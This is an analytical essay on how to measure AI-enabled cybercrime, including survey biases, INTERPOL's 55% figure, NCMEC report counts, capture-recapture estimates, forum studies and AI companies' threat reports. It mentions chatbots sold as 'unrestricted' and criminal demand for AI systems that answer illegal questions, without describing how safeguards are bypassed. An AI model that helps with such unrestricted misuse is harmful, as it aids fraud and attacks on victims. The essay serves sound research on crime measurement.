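Most victims of cybercrime never report it. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a review for the research organisation GovAI, cites the head of the FBI's complaint centre as saying that its complaints represented only 10 to 12% of American victims in 2016. Britain's National Crime Agency puts the reporting rate at around 14%. If the share of victims who complain rose from 10% to 12%, the number of complaints would grow by a fifth without any increase in crime.

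### A few answers can make up most of the total

Victim surveys largely avoid that problem and are fairly good at counting victims, but they are much worse at estimating total losses. Suppose 2,000 respondents represent a country of 200 million adults. Each respondent represents 100,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $5 billion to the national estimate.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, argue that most estimates of cybercrime losses come from a handful of survey answers. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft and excluded two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and the other because it contradicted the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the published estimate of $15.6 billion, bringing it to about $53 billion, close to the FTC's estimates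 of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. With them excluded, identity theft losses seem to have collapsed in 2006 and then recovered.

Survey estimates of losses are fragile partly because few respondents have lost anything. If 2% of 1,000 people are victims, 20 people supply all the information about losses. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if those losses are as unequal as American wealth, about half the estimate comes from one person. Mistakes and lies also tend to push the total up, because a reported loss can't be below zero but has no upper limit. Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer a survey about crime. If victims are rare and five times as likely to respond, the survey overstates their number about fivefold.

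Even with honest answers and perfect sampling, a survey can badly misestimate losses that are concentrated among a few people. If one adult in 10,000 lost $1 million a year to fraud in a country of 200 million adults, their losses would total $20 billion. A survey of 2,000 adults would have about an 18% chance of including at least one of them. The estimated total would be $100 billion if it included one and zero if it included none, so it could never be right. Lukosiute and colleagues have a similar worry about the British government's survey of firms, which collected cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, although a few British employers have more than 100,000 staff.

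Florêncio and Herley conclude that the loss surveys of their time should not be trusted at all. That seems right for the dollar totals, but it doesn't follow for a count of victims, because each respondent can add at most one. They also recommend that surveys publish the median loss alongside the average. In the FBI complaints they examined, the average was $5,580 and the median was $575, which suggests that a few very large losses pull up the average.

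### Victims rarely know whether the offender used AI

Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used generative AI. A grandmother who has sent $5,000 to a caller who sounded like her grandson can't easily tell whether the voice was cloned or someone was imitating him over a poor connection. Someone who clicked on a phishing link has even less evidence, because either a chatbot or a criminal who writes well could have produced the email. A hacked company may find the malicious code but not the conversation in which an AI system wrote it. The victim of a sexual deepfake at least knows that the picture is fake, but not always which software made it.

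Asking victims whether the offender used AI measures suspicion as much as AI use. Suppose 20 of 100 fraud victims faced AI, and half of those 20 suspect it. If a fifth of the other 80 also suspect it, 26 victims say yes. The survey's 26% is close to the true 20%, but 16 of the 26 are wrong. If a year of news stories about voice cloning then doubles the number of the 80 who suspect AI, the survey result rises to 42%, even though offenders are using AI exactly as often as before.

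A survey could ask victims what they saw and heard, including whether the caller sounded like a particular relative, whether there was live video, and whether the message mentioned personal details. If a growing share of victims reported hearing a relative's voice, that would be decent evidence of voice cloning, because few criminals could previously imitate a stranger's relative. Asking about voices would not help with written scams.

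### How INTERPOL arrived at 55%

In August 2026 INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". News outlets repeated the figure, including Semafor in *AI boosting cybercrime in Africa, warns Interpol* (2026). It sounds as if someone had checked the crime reports and found AI in more than half of them.

The 55% figure comes from a questionnaire answered by 36 of the 49 African member countries that INTERPOL surveyed, according to its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026). The question about the use of AI in cybercrime cases offered the options "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure". The 55% is the sum of 47% for "occasionally" and 8% for "frequently".

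These are almost certainly percentages of countries, because a single crime cannot involve AI "occasionally". The figures also fit a total of 36 countries, since 17 of 36 is 47% and 3 of 36 is 8%. INTERPOL seems to have learned that officials in 20 countries see AI in cybercrime at least occasionally. The confusion starts in the assessment, which describes the 55% as a share of "cybercrime cases", and the press release repeated it.

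The share of crimes could be far lower. If "occasionally" meant one case in twenty, "frequently" meant half, and the other 16 countries had no AI cases, the average across countries would be about 6.5%. The share could also be higher than officials think, since many are poorly placed to judge. In the same survey, only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats.

The rise in INTERPOL's loss figures may reflect a single police investigation more than a change in crime. Reported losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and identified victims from 35,000 to 87,000. INTERPOL attributes the rise mainly to AI-facilitated scams, credential theft and automated deception. The average loss per victim was about $5,500 in both years, so nearly all of the growth in losses came from the larger number of victims identified. INTERPOL's assessment also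 describes a police operation against one network in Zambia that had taken $300 million from 60,000 people. If the 2025 totals include that network, it accounts for more than the whole increase in both losses and victims.

### What a news-based database adds

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in news articles, and it filed the INTERPOL story as an incident titled *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026). The entry's AI-written summary presents the region's total losses from reported cybercrime as losses from AI crime, listing criminal uses of AI "resulting in $484 million in losses". The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view. But the entry records the publication of a questionnaire, and anyone who counts entries to see whether AI harm is growing will include it.

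Such databases are useful for learning what kinds of misuse exist, but they are poor at showing how common each kind is, because journalists write about cases that are new, shocking or expensive. Journalists may stop covering deepfake video calls that cost companies millions once such cases are familiar, so the number of entries could fall even as the crime becomes more common.

Extrapolating from databases of costly events can also overstate total losses. In 2018 RAND took about 900 hacking incidents with known costs, worked out what share of revenue each victim had lost, and applied those shares to whole industries. The total was $22.5 trillion a year, about 22% of the world's economic output. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that this method treats every firm in an industry as if it had suffered an attack bad enough to enter the database. They read RAND's figures as theoretical maximums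 and note that RAND was not trying to measure actual losses.

### The jump in AI reports to NCMEC

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. US law requires online companies to tell its CyberTipline when they find suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, a 22-fold rise from 2024 to 2025.

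Press accounts early in 2026 attributed most of the jump to Amazon. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) reported that "the vast majority" of the 2025 reports came from the company, which had scanned data intended for training its AI models. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Its software had compared files with a database of known images of real victims.

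NCMEC's own breakdown confirms that Amazon sent most of the reports.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users who used AI on an existing abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
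| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | 3,000 |

Fewer than one report in 200 thus concerned a user known to have made or kept AI abuse material. Yet for about six months, journalists and a US senator's office took the half-year figure of 485,000 reports as evidence of a huge number of AI-made images, though 380,000 of the reports were Amazon's. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the misunderstanding to the reporting form, which had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it when a user made an abuse image, when a user typed a request for one, and when a scan found an old photograph in training data. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag anything remotely similar, so many of its reports were false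 alarms.

Pfefferkorn then concluded that "there never was a massive increase in AI-CSAM", which goes further than the evidence. In the breakdown that NCMEC later published, 182,000 reports from 2025 involved users who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material, nearly three times the number of AI-related reports of every kind in 2024. In most of these cases, someone used AI on an existing abuse file, often for an unclear purpose. More companies may also have started looking for such material. But the Internet Watch Foundation, whose analysts identify the images themselves, also saw growth. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the foundation found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The increase in AI-made abuse material is probably real and large, but we cannot measure its size from tipline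 reports.

Some news articles now exclude Amazon's reports from the count. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) does this and warns that reports are not the same as victims or images. The resulting count is better, but a third of the remaining reports do not explain how AI was involved.

The number of files labeled AI-generated also depends on who does the labeling. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked about 11,000 of the files they sent to NCMEC as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff marked 158,000, about 14 times as many.

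A change in the law, like a change at one company, can increase the number of reports without any increase in the crime itself. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows a 323% rise in reports of child sex trafficking after a 2024 law required companies to report it. NCMEC says the new reports give a more realistic picture of a crime that was already happening.

### How well do we know the baseline?

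Converting a forecast that AI will raise cybercrime by some percentage into dollars requires knowing what cybercrime costs. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates for this purpose, 20 of which were their own rough calculations from other people's data. They found published figures ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year.

Their estimate of global losses from the FBI data depends heavily on the assumptions. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses in 2024. Assuming that losses are proportional to the size of the economy, the world loses 3.8 times as much as America. The global total is then $631 billion if victims report a tenth of all losses, and $70 billion if they report nine tenths. People who lose a fortune are probably more likely to report it than people who lose $50, so multiplying reported losses by ten may well overstate the total.

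For losses to businesses, the reviewers preferred the British government's 2025 survey. Of the firms in it, 43% had suffered a breach or attack, and 16% of those suffered real consequences. The worst incident cost the affected firms £8,260 on average, or about $726 per firm when spread over all firms. The reviewers multiplied this by 3 to allow for each firm's other incidents, by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to go from Britain to the world. This gave a little under $180 billion, which they rounded to $200 billion.

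They acknowledge that the 3 is a judgement. Counting only the worst incident would replace it with 1 and put the global figure at about $60 billion. Treating all of a typical firm's 20 or so attacks as equally bad would replace it with 20 and put the figure at about $1.2 trillion. The reviewers reasonably think the truth is nearer the low end, because one bad incident usually accounts for most of a firm's losses, but there isn't enough data to be sure.

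Adding $200 billion for individuals and $100 billion for defence spending brings the estimate of annual damage to about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased that by 20%, the extra damage would be about $100 billion, enough to cross the thresholds at which some AI companies say they would need stronger safeguards. The same 20% increase would add $20 billion at the low end of the interval and $200 billion at the high end. The reviewers conclude that existing data could not be used to detect such an increase directly.

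The $500 billion estimate also combines data from different periods. The figure for individuals comes from a survey of about 10,000 Americans in the summer of 2020, before ChatGPT existed, while the business survey is from 2025, when many criminals had chatbots. The total therefore doesn't describe the world either before or after generative AI. It is still accurate enough to show that estimates in the tens of trillions are far too high, and that even a modest percentage increase would be serious.

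### Estimating the cases on no list

If two organisations keep separate lists of offenders, the overlap between the lists can help estimate how many offenders are on neither. Biologists use this idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many have marks. Criminologists call it *capture-recapture*.

Suppose one AI provider bans 400 people for fraud and another bans 300, and 60 people appear on both lists. The first provider had thus caught 60 of the second provider's 300, or one in five. If those 300 are typical of all the offenders, the first provider must have caught one in five of everybody, and its 400 bans imply 2,000 offenders. In symbols, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the overlap:

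***N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000**

The two lists contain 640 different people, so another 1,360 have escaped both providers.

The formula assumes that being banned by one provider does not change a person's chance of being banned by the other. This assumption fails if the companies share intelligence. If tips from one provider to the other doubled the overlap, only 30 people would have appeared on both lists without the tips, and the true number of offenders would be 400 × 300 / 30 = 4,000. If links between the lists multiply the overlap by *k*, the correct answer is *k* times what the formula gives.

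The usual margin of error accounts for chance in who gets caught, but not for two security teams sharing information. With an overlap of 60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,600 to 2,400, which excludes the true figure of 4,000.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Offenders use false names, so investigators will fail to recognise some of them on the second list. If they spot only 45 of the 60 matches, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 2,667. Offenders who stick to one provider also shrink the overlap, and someone who opens five accounts may count as five people. Offenders who run an openly downloadable model on their own computers cannot appear on either list, so the calculation leaves them out.

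With three or more lists, statisticians can check for some of the links between them. Three lists divide the known cases into seven groups, according to which lists each case appears on. In *multiple systems estimation*, statisticians fit a model to the sizes of these groups, with terms for links such as police passing names to charities, and use it to estimate the size of the eighth group, the people on no list.

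The method's best-known use in Britain was to estimate the number of victims of modern slavery. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, started from 2,744 potential victims whom organisations had identified in 2013 and estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 in total, or about three unknown victims for each known one. Silverman did the work at the Home Office while the government was preparing the strategy behind its Modern Slavery Act, and called the findings tentative because some of the assumptions were hard to check. Bales, Hesketh and Silverman (2015), in *Modern slavery in the UK*, presented the method to a wider audience.

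Other statisticians later criticized the British model, using simulated datasets for which they knew the true answer. The model assumed that some possible links between lists did not exist, and kept the remaining links only if they were statistically significant. With few cases, a real link can easily fail that test. The critics found that this way of choosing a model made the estimate look much more reliable than it was, even when the links assumed to be absent really were absent. They judged the whole procedure unsound when that assumption was false.

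Multiple systems estimation still has defenders. Reviewers at the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab assessed the options for the UK's anti-slavery commissioner, and wrote in Policing Insight that the best available were this method and some combination of sampling and careful surveys. They thought the 2014 estimate had followed standard principles more closely than any other for the UK. But British estimates have ranged from 10,000 to 136,000, depending on the method and the data, according to the Rights Lab's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Methods Scoping Review*. Some of that spread may reflect changing definitions, since more offences now count as modern slavery.

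The critics' objection to the choice of model applies more strongly to AI misuse, because agencies that look for trafficking victims at least meet the person, whereas an AI company sees only an account. Providers trying capture-recapture should record which bans began with a tip from another company, so that analysts can remove those from the overlap. They should also publish estimates for a range of *k* values. In the example, raising *k* from ½ to 2 raises the estimate from 1,000 to 4,000 offenders, a wide range but more informative than the 640 on the lists.

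*Network scale-up* estimates the size of a hidden group by asking ordinary people how many of its members they know, so nobody has to confess. If 2,000 respondents know 300 people each, they can report on 600,000 acquaintances, and if they count 600 who have made a sexual deepfake, the estimated rate is 0.1%. But people don't know everything about their acquaintances. If respondents know about only a fifth of the deepfake makers among them, the true rate is 0.5%. The method therefore works much better for behaviour that people show off to friends, such as passing round fakes at school, than for behaviour they hide.

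*Respondent-driven sampling* starts with a few known members of a group, who each recruit others for a small payment, and those recruits do the same. A fraudster who knows fifty others is about ten times as likely to be recruited as one who knows five, so analysts give the better-connected fraudster's answers a tenth of the weight. This could produce a fair estimate of the share of a city's fraudsters who use AI. It would not normally show how many fraudsters there are, and it would miss anyone who works alone.

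### What a count can say about uplift

A victim survey with a large enough sample can show that more people are becoming victims. A difference between 5% and 6% in the share of adults who suffer fraud could easily arise by chance between two surveys of 2,000 people, but not between two surveys of 30,000. Errors that stay the same from year to year largely cancel out, as in repeated surveys of offenders. A 20% rise in victims is therefore detectable, even though a 20% rise in the world's losses is not. A rise in victims would not by itself show that AI caused it, because payment apps, unemployment and police budgets also change.

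A complete count of AI-assisted harm would put a rough upper limit on harm uplift. If criminals used AI in frauds worth $10 billion, taking AI away could have prevented at most $10 billion of fraud. The limit is rough because an AI-assisted hack may supply stolen data to fraudsters who never use AI. But no existing count is close to complete, and a limit calculated from an incomplete count can be too low. The 7,000 NCMEC reports of users who generated or possessed AI abuse material can't serve as an upper limit, because they leave out people who make such images on their own computers.

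Counts are most informative about AI-made abuse images. Analysts can often recognise the material, and recorded growth has been so fast that moderate errors can't explain all of it. But they don't know how many of the people making such images would otherwise have collected photographs of real children, or done nothing. Large victim surveys can track the number of fraud victims but can rarely show which cases involved AI. Victims of computer intrusion seldom see the attacker's tools, and the losses are concentrated in a few very large cases.

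## Reading what offenders write, sell and leave behind

Victims of a scam or a hack rarely see the tools behind it, but offenders leave written evidence. They ask for advice on forums, advertise services, type requests into chatbots and abandon notebooks when they flee. This material can show at what stage of a crime offenders use AI, though only for offenders who talk, sell or get caught.

### One fraud, step by step

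The criminologist Derek Cornish set out *crime script analysis* in 1994. The analyst breaks an offence into the steps an offender must complete, works out what each step requires, and asks which requirement is hardest to meet, because that is where a new tool matters most.

In the scam known as "pig-butchering", a stranger spends weeks befriending someone online and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment.

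| Step | What the gang needs | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Create a false identity | photos, and accounts that pass identity checks | invented faces, faked video for the checks |
| Make first contact | messages in the target's language | translation, endless variation |
| Build trust for weeks | patient staff who remember each victim | more conversations per worker, cloned voices |
| Present the investment | a believable website | faster design, though templates already exist |
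| Take and launder the money | bank accounts in other people's names | little that is obvious |

Suppose a gang sends 10,000 first messages. If 5% of people reply, a tenth of those come to trust the scammer and a fifth of those pay, the gang gets 10 victims. If AI translation doubles the replies to 1,000 and the other rates hold, it gets 20. But if its 50 workers can each keep up only 10 conversations, half the people who reply get no answer, and there are still 10 victims. Software that lets each worker handle 20 conversations would bring the number back to 20, but if the gang has bank accounts for only 12 payments, it gets 12. An experiment on how convincing AI's messages are would test one step of this script and miss the limits set by workers and bank accounts.

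Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, tried to see where in the process of fraud AI is catching on. They sorted nine communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network, into six stages of fraud, then searched about 373,000 posts and comments for AI terms such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake". Only 1,102 matched, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The communities on banks and on money laundering had eight matches between them, compared with about 30 if they had matched at the rate found in the communities that share fraud techniques.

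The gap fits the script above, in which AI does little for laundering. But a fraudster can use ChatGPT constantly without mentioning it, and the stage that Sundriyal and colleagues call "execution" includes only one community, which is about banks and where nobody would post the messages of a romance scam. They also write in their abstract that AI "saturates" the communities where people share knowledge, although only about one item in a hundred mentions it even in the hacking community.

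### Interviews and abandoned papers

People who have worked in scams can describe the steps that forums leave out. Benzinga's *Chinese gangs use ChatGPT to defraud US real estate agents* relays a Reuters interview with Okindo, a man rescued from a scam compound, who said he and others had to use the free version of ChatGPT to write messages luring Americans into fake cryptocurrency investments. Frank on Fraud's *Every Scammer in the Compound Now Uses ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research from Ben Gurion University and other institutions, in which every scammer interviewed from late 2024 through 2025 reported using AI in their daily work. The article describes a trafficked worker who had never written a convincing English sentence and now runs 30 online romances at once.

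If that worker is typical, AI has removed two limits in the script: language and the number of conversations per person. The article's subtitle extends the finding to "100% of workers in fraud operations", but interviews can't establish that because they reach only people willing and able to talk. Many former workers also fear prosecution, so they may describe their part as more mechanical than it was. Still, an interviewer can ask how many people a worker wrote to before and after the software arrived, which forum posts seldom mention.

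Researchers can also examine the software that offenders use. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that worked with the Associated Press, examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. The tools' makers had built in models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Associated Press investigation, carried by the Altoona Mirror (2026), reports that the tools let scammers work across dozens of languages. It also cites an analysis of cryptocurrency payments by the firm TRM Labs, which found that scammers who bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars.

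Those tens of millions are what the buyers earned, and some buyers would have earned a lot without the tools. The same payment records could support a better estimate. If an analyst can date a purchase, they can compare the buyer's income before and after it with the income of similar scammers who bought nothing.

Papers left in a scam compound are useful because nobody wrote them for outsiders. *Abandoned Cambodian scam hub exposes brutality, banality of fraud* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), a Reuters story, quotes a notebook entry from October 2025 recording that callers had met "only abuse and scam answers" that day. Court cases and company reports rarely include such failures, but researchers can't calculate the chance of success without them. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes reporters going through scam scripts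 at another compound. A dated series of such scripts could show when a gang stopped sending everyone the same lines.

### The CrimeBB study

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is one of the first empirical studies of how cybercrime communities are adopting AI. It uses CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model" and found 808,526 threads. They kept the 97,895 that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Because "model" and "prompt" have other uses, many of these threads have little to do with AI.

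The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes the study as an analysis of 100 million posts. The researchers searched an archive of that size but closely read only 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and 300 from groups that a computer had formed by topic. The other 2,603 were all the threads that a language model had flagged as discussing "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain words and letting AI write it. Two researchers coded the threads by themes they identified as they read. The themes covered AI tools sold for crime, coding and skill, automation, money-making schemes, deception of individuals, and the forums' own culture. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

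Beginners seemed to gain little from AI. The forums were full of requests for free access to "Dark AI", meaning chatbots sold as having no safety limits, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these had taught anyone to hack or helped a novice build a working tool. The apparent developers of one much-reported product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Novices already had ready-made scripts, which worked better for them than AI-generated code they couldn't correct. Skilled programmers saved time, mostly on ordinary programming tasks they would once have looked up online. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability.

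AI was most useful in schemes that already relied on volume, such as filling websites with articles to earn advertising money, running social media bots, and selling fake sexual chats. One seller described answering customers with a cloned voice in real time and, in a few cases, appearing on video with a false face. Some fraudsters complained that AI had hurt them because lonely people were talking to chatbots instead and exposure to fakes had made others suspicious. If they are right, AI both adds to the harm from romance fraud and reduces some of it.

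The way the threads were chosen affects how strong the evidence is for each finding. The language model searched for threads in which people said that AI had changed how they worked or got them past an obstacle, so finding almost no successful beginners among the threads it flagged is fairly strong evidence about coding. The evidence on fraud is weaker. Hughes and colleagues report that the flagged threads alone gave a "wholly misleading" picture, and that some common uses turned up only in the other 600. Reading those threads as well makes it less likely that they missed something common. However, a use that occurs in one thread in 300 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 300, even though the full collection would contain over 300 such threads.

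### When silence counts as evidence

Much of the conclusion rests on what people did not post. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were giving criminals large gains, someone would be selling guides, tools or services based on it, as happened with earlier innovations. They found almost no trade in AI agents to run the logistics of cybercrime.

How much a lack of evidence on criminal forums proves depends on how likely the evidence would be to appear there. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that AI has or has not transformed some type of crime, and that forums would show no sign of a transformation if none had happened. If a transformation would be visible on forums 80% of the time, finding no sign of one lowers its probability from 50% to about 17%. If it would be visible 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. The first assumption seems about right for beginners,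 who learn by asking in public, but the second is closer for a professional gang that has its own programmers and so has no reason to post.

Forum users can also say little about a method because it works. Discussion of automated article-writing peaked early in the CrimeBB data and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that this was because the methods had started to work and people no longer needed help. They interpret the lack of discussion about agents differently because no burst of success stories came before it. But one forum user in their data remarked that the successful minority "would never want to attract any attention".

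What people post may be untrue. Sellers exaggerate, novices boast, and some participants are not criminals. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, warn that security firms and governments plant analysts on the forums, and that these analysts must post regularly to stay credible. Established programmers also have a motive to understate AI's abilities. One explained why AI could not write good malicious software, then added that he was "probably trying to protect" his job.

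Dupont and colleagues partly answer the objection about skilled groups by including forums that vet their members. Working with the security company Flare Systems, they searched for discussions of AI's malicious uses between January and July 2025. They found 12,707 threads and kept 163, which came from 21 forums and contained 2,264 messages. They rated 32% of the threads as technically advanced. Their codes followed the stages of adopting an innovation, from hearing of it and forming an opinion to trying it and adapting it. The most common theme, at 24% of the coded material, was using ordinary AI products for crime. Doubts and worries about AI made up 18%.

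Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", with more promise in scams than in malicious software. This agrees with the CrimeBB study, and the agreement adds some support because the two teams had different data and included different levels of skill. But both relied on forums, so both would miss the same groups who don't post there. Dupont and colleagues also left out threads on sexual images as peripheral to their question, so their study provides no evidence about the harm that AI may have changed most.

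Neither study covers 2026, and AI systems have since become far better at writing and running code without supervision. A forum user who complained in March 2025 that AI code was "full of mistakes" was describing tools that have since been replaced several times. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a major innovation could appear in 2026. Their finding is best read as a record of what the models of 2023 to 2025 did for ordinary cybercriminals.

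### What AI companies see

Most of the later evidence that conflicts with the CrimeBB study comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Help Net Security reported the same analysis under the headline *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, which seems to contradict the CrimeBB study.

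Both could be right. A company can see a person with little skill attempt an advanced technique through its model, whether or not that person posts on a forum. Its records hold the timestamped requests, including those the model refused, and the plans that failed. Victims don't see these, and police see them only in the cases they investigate. The records can show that someone asked for help with step three of a script, got it, and moved on to step four.

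Threat reports based on such records resemble what doctors call a *case series*, which describes patients with a condition but has no comparison group. A good case series can establish that something happens, and often how, but not how frequently it happens or what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges the first limit, stating that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that the company found. The report gives about 37 pages to cyber operations and four to scams and fraud, so anyone judging frequency by page count would conclude that fraud is rare.

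The 832 accounts also don't provide a denominator (the total from which they came). Anthropic chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because it knew enough about what they had done. Help Net Security reports 13,873 recorded actions, or about 17 per account. Someone who made one malicious request and gave up would have left too little detail to be included, so the sample probably overstates how capable and persistent the average offender is. Anthropic also doesn't know how many offenders it missed, though comparing lists of banned accounts across providers might help estimate that number.

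Anthropic's September report defines uplift as how much more harm actors caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Anthropic's staff can observe how fast a group works with AI, but they have to estimate how fast the same group would have worked without it, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well they know how such groups worked before. A stronger method would take groups that investigators had followed for years and compare their attacks before and after they started using the model.

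A provider also cannot see offenders who use other systems. Dupont and colleagues found 61 threads discussing legal AI products, of which 52% mentioned ChatGPT, 28% DeepSeek and 20% Claude. Offenders recommended DeepSeek partly because they could run it on their own computers, where no company keeps a log. Those who worry most about being watched are the most likely to switch, so a provider with good monitoring may see a falling share of serious offenders. Only one case in Anthropic's September report involves its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and it is a case of illicit copying. Perhaps few offenders misused these models, or those who did were harder to catch.

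OpenAI and Google publish reports of the same kind. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) described state-backed hackers who used its Gemini model to work faster but gained no new abilities from it, and OpenAI took a similar view of its own cases in October 2025. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. AI therefore protects victims as well, but the ratio doesn't measure how much damage either use did or prevented.

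Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because the companies generally keep the data private. The companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate misuse, since a dramatic case advertises a powerful model and a vigilant company, while too many cases invite regulation. Academics have disagreed about Anthropic's report on a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude in 2025. Dupont and colleagues cited it as a thorough analysis, while Hughes and colleagues cited a rebuttal that stressed how often the attacks had failed. Companies would resolve more of this uncertainty by letting outside researchers classify a random sample of banned accounts, and by publishing how many accounts they had reviewed, than by releasing another set of striking cases.

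### Would this offence have happened without the model?

Court files show single cases in more detail. Police can seize a suspect's phone and recover the chat history along with web searches, purchases and messages to friends, so researchers can see the AI system alongside the suspect's other sources of help. The files are a poor guide to how often offenders use AI, because they exist only where police caught someone, looked for chats and found them.

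To judge whether AI made the difference in a case, an investigator needs to know whether the offender had already decided to act, whether they had tried and failed without AI, what the model supplied, and how easily they could have found it elsewhere. The order of events matters. The evidence that AI made the difference is much stronger if someone spent a year failing to build a device and succeeded a week after asking a chatbot than if they asked a chatbot about a plan already under way.

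In May 2025 Guy Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. According to US prosecutors, he had used an AI chat application that January to research explosives made from fertiliser. They also accused Daniel Park of shipping Bartkus about 180 pounds of the main chemical and staying at Bartkus's house, where the two ran experiments. Park died in custody before trial, so no court tested the allegations.

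On those facts, the bombing would very probably have happened without the chatbot. Bartkus had a supplier and a partner who shared his aims, and bombers had used the same type of explosive in Oklahoma City in 1995. The chatbot saved him some searching. It may also have made the bomb more powerful, which would count as uplift in damage even if the attack would have happened anyway. To find out whether it did, investigators would need to compare what the chatbot told him with what he and Park already knew and with what they built.

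Even a perfect file can't always answer the question. Suppose 5 in 1,000 attempts succeed with AI and 4 in 1,000 succeed without it, and AI never causes an attempt to fail. Then one in five successes with AI would not have happened otherwise:

**(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (5 − 4) / 5 = 20%**

But all five offenders used AI and all five succeeded, so their files may not show which one depended on it. An investigator should therefore give each offender a 20% chance of having depended on it. Adding up these chances over many cases gives an estimate of the extra offences, but *p*₀ has to come from another source. The total would also leave out people who didn't attack because a chatbot refused to help or talked them out of it, since they wouldn't end up in court.

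Whether a crime would have happened without AI is a more useful question for a bombing than for a business that defrauds people every day. The compound where Okindo worked would surely have run scams without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's contribution there depends on how many more people the compound reached by using it, and one worker's chat history can't show that.

### Prices and job adverts

If AI makes a criminal skill easier to come by, the price of hiring someone with that skill should fall. Prices are useful evidence because buyers and sellers back their beliefs with money, and because the effect would show up in prices even if the most successful users never wrote about using AI.

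The forum studies include a few prices. In 2023, one seller in the CrimeBB data offered fake nude pictures of "any girl" for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues take this market as a sign that safety limits on mainstream tools were having some effect, since buyers would not pay for something a free app would do, and suggest tracking these prices over time. In the Dupont data, a buyer in May 2025 offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up an AI system that would answer illegal questions, so the skill needed to run such a system was evidently still worth paying for. Another seller offered Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80, so list prices can overstate what criminals pay for AI.

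A falling price can have more than one cause, so researchers also need the number of sales. If the price of phishing kits halves while sales double, sellers have probably found a cheaper way to make them. If sales halve too, buyers have probably lost interest, perhaps because banks improved their defences or because buyers now make their own kits with a chatbot. In that last case, the market for kits shrinks because AI has had a large effect. Forum prices are only asking prices, often from sellers who deliver nothing, and they can jump after a police raid.

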